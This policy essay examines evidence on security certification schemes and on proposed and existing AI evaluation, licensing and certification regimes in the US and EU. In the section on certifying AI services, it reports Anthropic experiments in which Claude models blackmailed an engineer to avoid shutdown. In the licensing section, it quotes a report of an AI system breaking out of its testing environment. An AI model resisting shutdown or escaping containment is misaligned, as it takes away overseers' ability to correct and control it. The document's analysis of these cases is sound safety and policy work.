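The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) cites an earlier report on 200 flaws as showing that the scheme's controls mitigated 99% of them. That figure seems to include 40 flaws that the controls only partly mitigated. For 38 of those 40, the firm was safe only once the vendor had released a patch, so a vendor that holds back a fix to keep its own certificate also leaves customers who follow Cyber Essentials exposed.

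The studies disagree about patching. It was the most useful control against the catalogued flaws but the least useful against the real breaches. It applied to 19 of the 45 breaches, so faster patching would not have helped in more than half of them. Firewalls and secure configuration each applied to 39. The results probably differ because a list of flaws favours patching, while many of the real attacks began with a deceptive email.

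Both results depend on the controls working as intended, and Such and colleagues assumed almost perfect adherence, which actual certificate holders may not achieve. *Mind the security gap*, a University of Strathclyde dissertation, notes high-profile compromises at British organisations that held the certificate at the time. The two studies are good evidence that the controls work, but neither compares certified organisations with uncertified ones.

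### Ninety-two per cent fewer claims

Insurance data compare certified organisations with uncertified ones. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, an October 2024 speech, a UK minister said the government could now prove that the scheme works, because certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim on their insurance. The figure comes from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies the certificate. An earlier official figure, based on 2022 claims, showed that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified organisations with the same policy.

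The difficulty is selection. Firms that seek a certificate may already be more careful than the rest, and would then have fewer break-ins even if the certificate did nothing. Suppose that careless firms claim ten times as often as careful ones, at 10% a year against 1%, and that 90% of certified firms are careful but only 20% of the others are. The claim rates would be

certified: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

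uncertified: 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2%.

Certified firms would make 77% fewer claims with no help from the certificate.

Certification itself probably explains some of the gap, unless certified and uncertified firms differ in ways other than carefulness. If every certified firm were careful and every other firm careless, careless firms would have to claim five times as often as careful ones to produce an 80% gap, and 12.5 times as often to produce a 92% gap. Firms are unlikely to be sorted that perfectly, so the difference in claim rates would have to be even larger for carefulness alone to explain the gap.

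British organisations with a turnover under £20 million get £25,000 of free insurance cover if they certify their whole organisation, according to CyberSmart's *Insurance Cover*. A small firm that receives insurance automatically may forget that it can claim, while one that looks for insurance may expect trouble. Anne W gives the 92% figure without the number of firms or claims, or any breakdown by size or industry, so outsiders cannot check how much these differences affect it.

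The official evaluation did not correct for selection either. It surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate, and weighted the answers so that the groups matched on size and nation only. DSIT had considered following organisations from before certification to at least a year afterwards, but chose the survey partly because it was quicker. The evaluation also measured opinions more than break-ins. For example, 82% of certificate holders were confident that the controls had improved their protection, but organisations without certificates were similarly confident about their own security.

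Certificate holders said they would very likely have adopted the controls anyway, which suggests strong selection. But 35% said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it. Those firms were not necessarily more careful to begin with, so the insurer could learn a lot by comparing their claims with those of uncertified firms of the same size and trade. A company that requires others to get certified creates a similar opportunity. IASME, which runs the scheme, mentions in its *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024) that the wealth manager St James's Place makes Cyber Essentials Plus compulsory.

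Security incidents can also lead organisations to improve their controls. In the UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), which interviews the same organisations repeatedly, those that had suffered a damaging incident were more likely to show improved adherence to all five controls at the next interview. If such organisations remain attractive targets, this would make the controls look less effective than they are. The survey could eventually separate cause from effect, but only 1,292 organisations had given two interviews, which DSIT considered too few to break down changes in security practice by incidents at both interviews.

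### Verizon's unbroken record

Verizon, which investigates payment card breaches, reported in 2018 that none of the breached organisations it had examined since 2010 fully complied with the card standard when they were breached. Compliance may protect organisations, as people often conclude from this finding, but the record could look the same if compliance made no difference.

Stevens and colleagues counted 851 requirements in the 2016 version of the standard. If a business meets each requirement on 99.5% of days and lapses are independent, the chance that it meets all of them on a particular day is 0.995^851, or about 1.4%. Even if compliance gave no protection, there would then be about a 50% chance that none of fifty breached companies was compliant. If the business met each requirement on 99.9% of days, its chance of full compliance would be 43%, and finding that all fifty breached companies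 were non-compliant would be very strong evidence that compliance protects companies.

The value of Verizon's finding therefore depends on how many unbreached companies are fully compliant. That number may be low, since most of the shopping sites that Rahaman, Wang and Yao scanned had disqualifying violations. An investigation after a breach would probably find more violations, because the investigators know where the attacker got in and have every reason to look for a lapse there. A standard this broad is also likely to forbid something the company did.

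Verizon could largely settle whether compliance protects against breaches by conducting equally thorough investigations of similar companies that had not been breached. If a substantial share were fully compliant, that would be strong evidence that compliance helps. Even then, the result would support following the standard every day more than holding a certificate, because a company can pass its annual assessment and stop complying a month later.

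### What makes firms comply

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), reviews seven American security regimes (its overview table lists eight) in fields that include nuclear power, chemical plants, health records and defence contracting. It links success to four elements: a capable body in charge, clear security requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement.

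The evidence comes mainly from cases in which one element was weak. The electricity industry's standards were voluntary for years, and some companies did not fully follow them until a 2005 law allowed penalties. The office that enforces health privacy rules lost 30% of its investigative staff between 2010 and 2023 while breaches rose. The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without reviewing its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and some plants found it no longer relevant.

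The most persuasive evidence comes from independent audits of organisations that had been assessing themselves. The Defense Department at first let contractors vouch for their own compliance. When auditors examined a sample in 2019, they found contractors without multifactor authentication and with poor protection of sensitive information. Health regulators found similar problems when they began auditing. In both fields, the audits revealed previously unnoticed gaps in basic protections that the rules already required, and these gaps were present at many organisations.

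All of this evidence concerns compliance. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that they had too little public data on security performance to conclude which approaches give the best security. Every regime they studied also had all four elements to some degree, so they could not compare these regimes with one that lacked them. The chemical plant programme's legal authority expired in 2023, which might have allowed a before-and-after comparison, but the agency that ran it can no longer enforce the rules that would supply the data.

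The report also gives some support for detailed rules over flexible ones, although the history of password expiry might suggest the opposite. A security manager told the researchers that the detailed rules for classified information were easier to understand and follow because they left little room for doubt. Small health care providers had to assess their own risks and struggled because they lacked the expertise.

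### Keys that stay out of reach

Ryan Hurst writes on Unmitigated Risk that the FIPS 140 requirement pushes buyers to build a boundary they usually want around their encryption keys. He acknowledges this benefit even though he objects to the old code that FIPS 140 keeps in service.

The usual tool for protecting a signing key is a hardware security module, a separate device that stores the key and uses it internally. A program sends in a document and gets back a signature, but never receives the key. An attacker who takes over the host computer may be able to request signatures for as long as the break-in lasts. An attacker who copied the key could forge signatures from anywhere until the owner noticed and replaced it.

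Hurst's example is the theft of a Microsoft signing key by the hacking group Storm-0558. The group used the key to forge login tokens, the digital passes that prove a user has signed in, and broke into customers' email accounts. Hurst says operational failures let the key end up outside its isolated signing environment, in an engineering environment that the attackers had compromised. It is uncertain whether the group got the key this way. If it did, a device that did not allow the key to be exported would have blocked that route.

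This is an argument for isolating keys, which a FIPS 140 certificate does not guarantee. OpenSSL's validated module, for example, was software that ran on the host computer. Hardware modules also have weaknesses, because they have to interpret the commands they receive, often with ageing code, and Hurst warns that one malformed command could let an attacker in. A buyer would do better to require both a key that cannot leave the device and prompt patches for the device's software. These requirements are compatible unless a certificate tied to one software version obstructs patching.

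### What the evidence favours

The best-supported requirements are short lists of basic protections for organisations that might otherwise lack them. Cyber Essentials certifies an organisation and requires prompt updates, so installing a patch helps the holder keep the certificate instead of cancelling it, as it does under FIPS 140. Its good results therefore don't carry over to regimes that certify one version of a product. For those, the main statistical evidence is the modest link that Janovsky and colleagues found between stricter Common Criteria evaluation and less severe flaws.

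There is also a good case for independent checks. The American audits found failures that self-assessment had missed. The randomised trial in Gujarat showed that more honest auditing can change what firms do, though the trial measured pollution rather than security.

A lottery for funded places could remove the selection problem for Cyber Essentials. IASME reports that a programme helped 311 small and vulnerable organisations reach the Plus level for free. If more organisations applied than such a programme could fund, a lottery would create two groups that were alike on average. Researchers would give both groups the same insurance and outside scans, then compare everyone who won a place with everyone who lost. They would include winners who did not finish certification, because leaving them out would reintroduce the selection problem.

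If 2% of firms make a claim each year and certification halves that rate, the trial would need about 2,300 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. That is far more than 311, but over 31,000 organisations held a current certificate in early 2024.

Measuring the net effect of a compulsory product regime is harder, because the study has to count the break-ins that the rule causes by delaying fixes as well as those it prevents. FedRAMP's 2027 rules offer an opportunity, because they drop the validation requirement for cloud services in classes A and B but keep it, with its allowance for patches, in class D. Researchers could record how long known flaws stay open, how many break-ins and outages follow, and how often weak encryption gets through, and then calculate

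effect of dropping the rule = (change in classes A and B) − (change in class D).

Subtracting the change in class D removes the effect of anything that applies equally to all services, such as a general rise in attacks. It would not remove the effect of attackers shifting towards the most sensitive services, which are in class D, so researchers would also need to track how often attackers try to break into each class.

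## The AI evaluation and licensing bodies now proposed or running

No US law requires developers to get a government licence before releasing a frontier model. The main proposed and existing arrangements differ in who does the testing and what can happen after a bad result.

| Arrangement | Who tests | What they examine | Can anyone block a release? | Who pays | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
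| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, with the NSA deciding | Cyber capabilities | No | Not specified | Signed in June, voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | The developer's safety rules and how well they work | Only by emergency order | The developer | House bill, in committee |
| Senate draft | In dispute | Catastrophic risks | Yes | Not reported | Talks stalled in September |
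| California and New York laws | The developer | Catastrophic risks | No | The developer | California's in force, New York's from January |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually the developer, sometimes an approved outside body | Safety and fundamental rights | Yes, sale depends on passing | The developer | Main duties postponed |
| EU AI Act, frontier models | The developer, with checks by the EU's AI Office | Large-scale risks | Yes, the AI Office can demand withdrawal | The developer, for its own tests | In force |

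### A federal test that developers can decline

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together. The partners are meant to use their early access to strengthen critical infrastructure against attack.

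The benchmark covers only cyber skills, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very helpful to someone building a biological weapon would not qualify. The order also states that it authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance, although some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press.

A voluntary framework can still put pressure on developers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asks whether the government might use the review period to impose "soft mandates". One way would be to buy only from developers that take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives reasons for companies to join or stay out. They may get closer cooperation on security from defence and civilian agencies, but they may also face probing questions about their training data and safety tests.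 If federal systems hold sensitive details of many models, attackers also have more reason to break into those systems.

The order attaches no consequences to passing the benchmark, so a developer has no certificate to lose by changing its model. Its weakness is that the benchmark is classified, so only the government and its chosen partners can check whether it is any good. Outside researchers found the flaw in Infineon's chips by studying keys that anyone could collect. They can't study this benchmark that way, so it could go out of date without the public noticing.

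A second federal body, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. The centre has no statute of its own, but the House Science Committee approved a bill in June that would give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act's private verifiers

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. It sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier has all the duties of the ones below it.

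| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, and register |
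| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

An auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. The maker of a Common Criteria product has a similar advantage when it defines what the laboratory will examine. To limit this problem, the bill would have a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, set minimum contents for every framework. At the largest companies, it would also have a verifier judge whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough.

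The verifier must report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften the report first. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it will do about any problems, and the verifier has another seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of getting the original report, the developer must send the government a summary that includes this opinion.

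A bad report doesn't stop a release, but if the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), a provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary must justify it again to renew it. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

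Blocking a model is therefore a temporary exception, whereas under a licence the developer would have to wait for permission. The order can be limited to certain users, or apply only while a particular safeguard is missing. But unless the Secretary decides otherwise, it also covers any new version made by retraining the suspended model. A developer that had retrained its model to remove the danger would still need the Secretary to lift or narrow the order before releasing the new version.

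Large developers would also have to register, and could not lawfully develop or run a frontier model without a current registration. The form requires only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill sets no safety test for accepting it, so registration would not work as a safety licence.

### What could go out of date, and who has reason to be lenient

The drafters evidently worried that tests would become obsolete. The Under Secretary must review the minimum framework rules every year, much more often than most security standards are revised. A verifier must explain how its methods will keep up with the technology, and it loses its licence if they become obsolete. It must also file a new report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. Under FIPS 140, by contrast, a flawed module can keep its certificate while the repair waits for approval.

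The thresholds are less flexible, because the Under Secretary may raise the limits for computing power, revenue and spending but may not lower them. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 10^25 in two years, and a company that trained only models of that size would have no obligations under the bill, however dangerous its models were. Congress would have to amend the law to cover such a company.

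States could not fill the gap either, because the bill would stop them from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. An earlier draft by the same sponsors would have restricted the states for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the official summary of the FRONTIER Act gives no end date. One national rule is easier for companies to follow than fifty state rules, but any mistake in it would apply everywhere.

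The developer chooses and pays both the auditor and the verifier, as polluting plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors before the trial there. The bill has several protections that Gujarat's old system apparently lacked. An auditor's fee cannot depend on the result, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. For verifiers, the bill leaves the details to conflict-of-interest rules that the Under Secretary would write. Auditors and verifiers would still hope to be hired again the next year, which was probably the main reason Gujarat's auditors lied.

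How much that matters depends on the chance of getting caught and the penalty. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" a finding, which could work much like Gujarat's back-checks if a different verifier carried it out. A verifier whose approved models turn out to be unsafe can lose its licence. But the bill protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Few organisations would dare to verify a frontier model without some protection, but under this version a careless verifier risks little beyond its licence.

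Verification would also start late. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers must hire a verifier within a year after the first licence is granted to one that can take on a client. If everyone used the full time, the first engagement would begin about 18 months after the bill became law, and the first report could come six months later. The duty to hire a verifier would never take effect if no qualified organisation applied for a licence.

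Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It went to two House committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no further action.

### The Senate draft and the state laws

Senate negotiators have considered going further. Their draft would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on Reuters reporting. The draft would also let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might get the power to ask developers for proof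 that they are taking reasonable steps.

The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Nobody had published a text by mid-September, and the talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). A separate bill would create an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release, compared with at most 30 days under the executive order.

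All these bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats are then set to control both chambers, which could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, according to Smith (2026) in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. But any bill would still have to survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

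For now, therefore, most US regulation of frontier AI comes from state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. It also requires developers to report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows only 72 hours for these reports. Neither law has the state test or approve models. They mainly let officials punish developers that break their own published promises or hide incidents. Illinois legislators also passed a frontier safety bill in 2026, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists all three states' measures as ones the FRONTIER Act would override.

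Laws of this type let a developer rewrite its framework whenever it learns something, so they carry little risk of lock-in. They also guarantee little, because the developer can use that freedom to weaken its own requirements.

### Europe's two systems

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for uses of AI and for frontier models. For uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, the provider must complete a conformity assessment before selling the system. The assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Most providers assess themselves. If the AI is part of a product that already needs outside approval, as many medical devices do, the approved body that checks the product also assesses the AI. A substantially changed system needs a new assessment.

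The law specifies the results required and leaves most methods to technical standards written by Europe's standards organisations. Regulators must presume that a provider following an officially recognised standard complies with the matching parts of the law. The standard is voluntary, but a provider with a better method would have to prove that it was good enough. The cautious choice would be to follow the standard, much as administrators kept 90-day password expiry because no auditor would object to it.

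Missing standards can also change who does the testing. Providers of certain biometric systems may assess themselves only if they fully apply recognised standards, and otherwise need an outside body. The standards organisations missed their original 2025 deadline, which was a main reason for delaying the law. Most high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 postpone them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. That delay is probably better than forcing companies to certify against unfinished standards, though it leaves people without the law's protection in the meantime.

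Frontier models need no conformity assessment in the EU. Their developers must test them for large-scale risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties with fines. It can also evaluate a model itself and demand that the developer restrict or withdraw it. This power to stop a model after release is broadly similar to the one US senators were discussing.

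### Outside staff inside the companies

Some independent scrutiny of frontier models depends on private agreements. Anthropic has given access inside the company to staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and OpenAI has agreements with four outside assessors. METR has traditionally relied on donations instead of fees from AI companies, so it has less reason to be lenient than Gujarat's auditors had.

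The value of such an agreement depends partly on who may redact or delay a report. A company can have good reasons to redact, since some details would help attackers or competitors. But readers then have to take the assessor's word for the conclusion and cannot tell whether the company removed more than necessary.

An assessor that needs the company's permission to publish may be unable to warn anyone until the model is already on sale. The company has much less control if it can only ask for a delay, because the assessor can refuse.

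The scope of the assessment may matter more than either. An AI developer could exclude its weakest safeguards, much as the network camera's evaluation excluded attacks through the local network.

No law requires these arrangements, so presumably either company could end its own. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to explain each redaction, allow federal and state officials to request a review of any that seemed too broad, and let the government read the unredacted text.

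### Why some people want a licence

Supporters of licensing start from harms that nobody can undo. A manufacturer can repair or replace a faulty router, but once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can keep a copy, and no court can recall every copy. Instructions for a weapon can't be recalled either once a model has given them to someone.

A small calculation makes the argument more exact. Let p be the chance that a model would cause a catastrophe, c the chance that a test before release would reveal this, and H the cost of the harm. Let r be the share of that harm the government could still prevent by acting after release. If the test delays the model by D days, and each day's delay costs the public b, then requiring it is worthwhile when

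p × c × H × (1 − r) > D × b.

In a hypothetical example, an AI release has a 1% chance (p) of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. A test would catch half of such dangers but delay the release by 45 days at $5 million a day, for a total of $225 million. The value of the test depends on r, the share of the harm that action after release would prevent. If r is zero, the test saves $500 million on average and is clearly worth the delay. If r is 90%, it saves only $50 million. The savings equal the cost of the delay when r is 55%. Much of the disagreement about licensing is about p and r, and nobody has measured either of them well.

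The other main argument is that developers should not judge their own models, because they compete to release first and most of the harm from a mistake would fall on others. The audits of American defence contractors and health care providers showed how much self-assessment can miss even in ordinary cases.

Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act use both arguments to support a milder system. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Erin Houchin pointed to a leading AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and argued that such incidents should not be kept secret. Her colleague Suhas Subramanyam called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill only a first step.

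### Objections to a licence

Critics object that a licensing body would apply unclear standards in secret. The objection about clarity could apply to the FRONTIER Act, which defines an acceptable level of protection as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier might have to weigh faster drug research against a tiny chance of a great many deaths, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree. The bill requires published reports, with redactions, so outsiders could follow some of the reasoning. Secrecy is more of a concern with the executive order's benchmark, because its results stay classified. Full publication would carry risks too, since attackers could learn from a detailed test of hacking or weapons skills, and developers could train their models to pass it.

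In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Neel Guha and co-authors examined four popular proposals (disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing) and concluded that each could miss its aim or make matters worse because of technical or institutional limits. A licensing agency needs a reliable way to tell safe models from dangerous ones and people who can apply it, both of which are scarce. Relying on private verifiers only partly solves this problem. Before licensing a verifier, the Under Secretary would have to find every element of its plan adequate, which takes much the same expertise as testing the models. Verifiers also seem scarce, since METR has tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

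Licences might also protect large companies from competition, since approval costs are largely fixed. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, added to this concern when he asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023. Suppose a year of verification costs $10 million. That is about 0.3% of the budget for a company that spends $3.3 billion a year on AI, roughly the minimum for the FRONTIER Act's top tier, but 5% for one that spends $200 million. The bill avoids this problem by exempting the smaller company, which Representative Scott Franklin gave as a reason to support it. The objection is therefore much stronger against a licence for every frontier model than against this bill. However, the exemption would leave a small developer with a dangerous model without an outside verifier.

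The comparison with drug approval has its own difficulties. Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the Food and Drug Administration, and Carson Ezell take the idea seriously in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Approval gives companies a strong reason to run good experiments, because they cannot sell the product without them. But Carpenter and Ezell see several ways in which frontier AI fits the model badly:

- A drug is a fixed substance, while it is hard to say where one AI product ends and the next begins.
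- Drug trials measure known outcomes in patients. With AI, nobody can list all the possible harms or put reliable odds on them.
- A bad drug mostly hurts the people who take it, but harm from an AI model can spread to people who never used it.
- Many different companies may train, adapt and deploy the same model, so it is unclear which of them should apply for approval.

Harm to outsiders also strengthens the case for regulation, since people who never chose to use a model cannot protect themselves by avoiding it, but a trial on willing users would not measure that harm. Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval later, because they expect that experience with other kinds of AI regulation, and better testing methods, could overcome some of these difficulties. That is a reason to start with reports, audits and incident records, which would show whether the tests can predict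 harm before a licence depends on them. Supporters of licensing can fairly reply that the first clear evidence might be a catastrophe.

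## What happens to an AI certificate when the model or the test changes

An AI developer can change its service many times in the year after an evaluation. A certificate for the original version may soon describe a version nobody uses any more, or it may discourage the developer from releasing a safer one. The tests behind the certificate can also become less informative, even if the service doesn't change.

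### Five parts that can change

An AI service consists of more than the model's weights. The operator gives the model written instructions before each conversation. Filters and other safeguards screen what users ask and what the model answers. Tools let the model search the web, run code or send email. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples.

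If a law required a certificate for such a service, the certificate could name the exact version of each part or set limits on how each part may change.

| Part | Certificate for the exact version | Certificate that sets limits |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Names one file. Any retraining cancels it, even if the retraining removes a danger. | Names the tests that each retrained model must pass. A model that passes keeps the certificate. |
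| System instructions | Names the text. Correcting one sentence cancels it. | Lists what operators may not write. Other edits leave it valid. |
| Safeguards | Names one version of a filter. A better filter cancels it. | Sets the share of harmful requests that the filter must block. A new filter has to reach the same share. |
| Tools | Lists the tools. Adding one cancels it. | Lists the kinds of action the model may take. A tool that allows a new kind needs new tests. |
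| Users' fine-tuning | Covers the original model. A customer's version has no certificate. | Covers the fine-tuning service, including the developer's checks on each customer's version. |

Certificates for exact versions would force users to choose between a repaired product and a certified one, as OpenSSL's users had to in 2007. Certificates that set limits avoid this, but they depend on tests that can detect whether a change has made the service worse.

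That is hard because small changes can have large effects. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which Anthropic put its older Claude models in fictional situations where an AI can reach its goal by doing something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In one of these tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. Companies that build products on a model often rename it, so even a one-word edit to the instructions could affect its behaviour.

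Tools had a larger effect. Nearly all of the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats. Kutasov and colleagues think this was enough for models that people mostly used for chat, but not for models that could act through tools. A certificate based on chat tests would have been misleading once an operator connected tools, even though the weights had not changed.

Re-examining the whole service after every change takes an assessor a lot of work. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, tried to certify an open-source program that recognises emotions in faces. They used a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer for assessing an AI component as part of a larger system. The catalogue gave the work a useful structure but was cumbersome and slow to apply, even to a fairly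 small program. Some of the difficulty arose because the program no longer had an active development team.

### From locked algorithms to planned changes

Medical regulators faced this problem earlier. AI-enabled devices have been on the American market since 1995, according to *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*. At first the FDA mainly cleared "locked" algorithms, which produce the same output for the same input until the maker replaces them. A program that kept learning from new patients could come to behave differently from the version the FDA had reviewed.

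A locked algorithm is easier to certify, but its maker may have to submit a new application for each significant improvement. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) notes that approval of AI-enabled devices sometimes takes more than a year.

In 2019 the FDA proposed a way to approve some changes in advance. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can later make the listed changes without applying again. Congress has since written this into law for all types of medical device. Plans are optional and cover only changes that would otherwise need a new application, so ordinary security patches generally don't belong in one.

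The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts. FDA staff explained them in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025).

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change. It states whether the software will make the change automatically and whether the change will reach every device or only some.
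2. The modification protocol explains how the maker will carry out each change. It covers the data, the retraining, the tests (with pass marks fixed in advance) and the way the update reaches users.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together, against the original device.

One of the FDA's examples is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan lets the maker retrain the software to work faster, as long as sensitivity (the share of real cases it finds) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly clears) stay above set levels. If a retrained version is 20% faster and equally accurate, the maker can release it directly to hospitals. If the maker also wants to change the dose of the imaging drug, it has to apply again, because the plan did not mention the dose.

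The FDA recommends that a plan include only a few specific changes that the maker can test, and the device must keep its intended use. A plan therefore does not give blanket permission to let a device learn by itself or to swap in any new model, as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses. If a change does not meet its test criteria, the maker usually has to submit a new application or abandon the change.

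Few makers have used the option. According to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis found plans for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 72% of those plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for: the three parts above and a way of notifying users.

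Dabek and colleagues called the low use a possible missed opportunity and could not identify the barriers. The final guidance came out only in December 2024, after many of these makers had applied. Others may never have intended to retrain their software. Makers also have to predict what they will want to change, which is difficult in a fast-moving field. The figure is therefore poor evidence that the other 95% of devices are stuck with outdated algorithms. In October 2026 the FDA listed a new page of hypothetical examples for novel devices (FDA's *CDRH New* (2026)), which may help makers that were unsure what a plan could include.

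### An update to a lung scan reader

Fibresolve, from the American company IMVARIA, analyses chest scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024, along with a change control plan. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second image model that also uses the patient's age, sex and breathing capacity. When those details are missing, the software reverts to version 1.

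The plan required version 2 to meet the same minimum scores as version 1 and to be at most slightly less accurate. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on data from the 300 patients in Fibresolve's original trial.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Found the disease, out of 83 patients who had it | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
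| Correctly cleared, out of 217 patients who did not | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |

The two versions disagreed about 10 patients. Judging from the totals, version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about two. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The improvement may be real, but 300 patients are too few to be confident of it. The study, which comes partly from IMVARIA itself, describes the gain as modest and not statistically significant.

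The plan did what the FDA intended, since IMVARIA could make a useful change without a new application. It also sensibly protected against gradual decline by comparing updates with version 1. The new version only had to rule out a loss of 10 percentage points in that comparison, so a version that missed four more patients might well have passed. If each update had to match only the one before it, several such losses could add up.

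The fixed minimum is stricter. It requires sensitivity above 30% with the usual statistical confidence, which means a version would have to find about 33 of the 83 patients. Version 1 found 34, so an update that found just two fewer could fail.

Reusing the same patients makes the comparison cheap and direct, but the results become less reliable if a maker uses the test to choose between many candidates. If a company tests 20 new versions that are all as good as the old one, the best of them would seem to improve sensitivity by about five percentage points through luck alone, given a test with Fibresolve's margin of error. IMVARIA reports a single change that it had specified in advance, which avoids this problem, but a company that updates its model every month would find it harder to avoid.

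A frontier developer could write a similar plan for a filter, because it can specify which requests the filter must block. Such a plan would suit a new frontier model much less well. IMVARIA knew which disease its update had to find, but nobody can list in advance everything a new general model will be able to do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that capabilities can change suddenly as models grow.

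### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act also lets providers change high-risk systems without a new conformity assessment if they defined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A change after sale that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment counts as a "substantial modification" if it affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose, and the system then needs a new assessment.

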